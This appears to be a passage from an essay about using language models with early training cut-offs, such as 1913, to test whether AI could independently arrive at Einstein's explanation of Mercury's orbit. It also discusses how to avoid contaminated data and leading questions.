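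Larger models with early cut-off dates now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, including ones with cut-offs of 1900, 1913 and 1930. The 1913 model could make an interesting test, because Einstein explained Mercury's motion two years later, and Newcomb's figure, special relativity and Riemann's geometry were already in print. Researchers would have to make sure that the training data contained no later text. These models are also small by current standards, so a failure would be weak evidence of what a larger one could do.

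The wording of the question could also give too much away. A researcher who asks the model to explain Mercury's motion has told it which anomaly matters, which astronomers at the time had no way of knowing. It would be fairer to give the model every unexplained result that physicists knew of in 1913 and ask what, if anything, was wrong with their theories. The researchers would recognise a correct answer because they have read Einstein. If the model proposed a rival to a theory that people accept today, they would have no known answer to compare it with and would have to judge it by its predictions.
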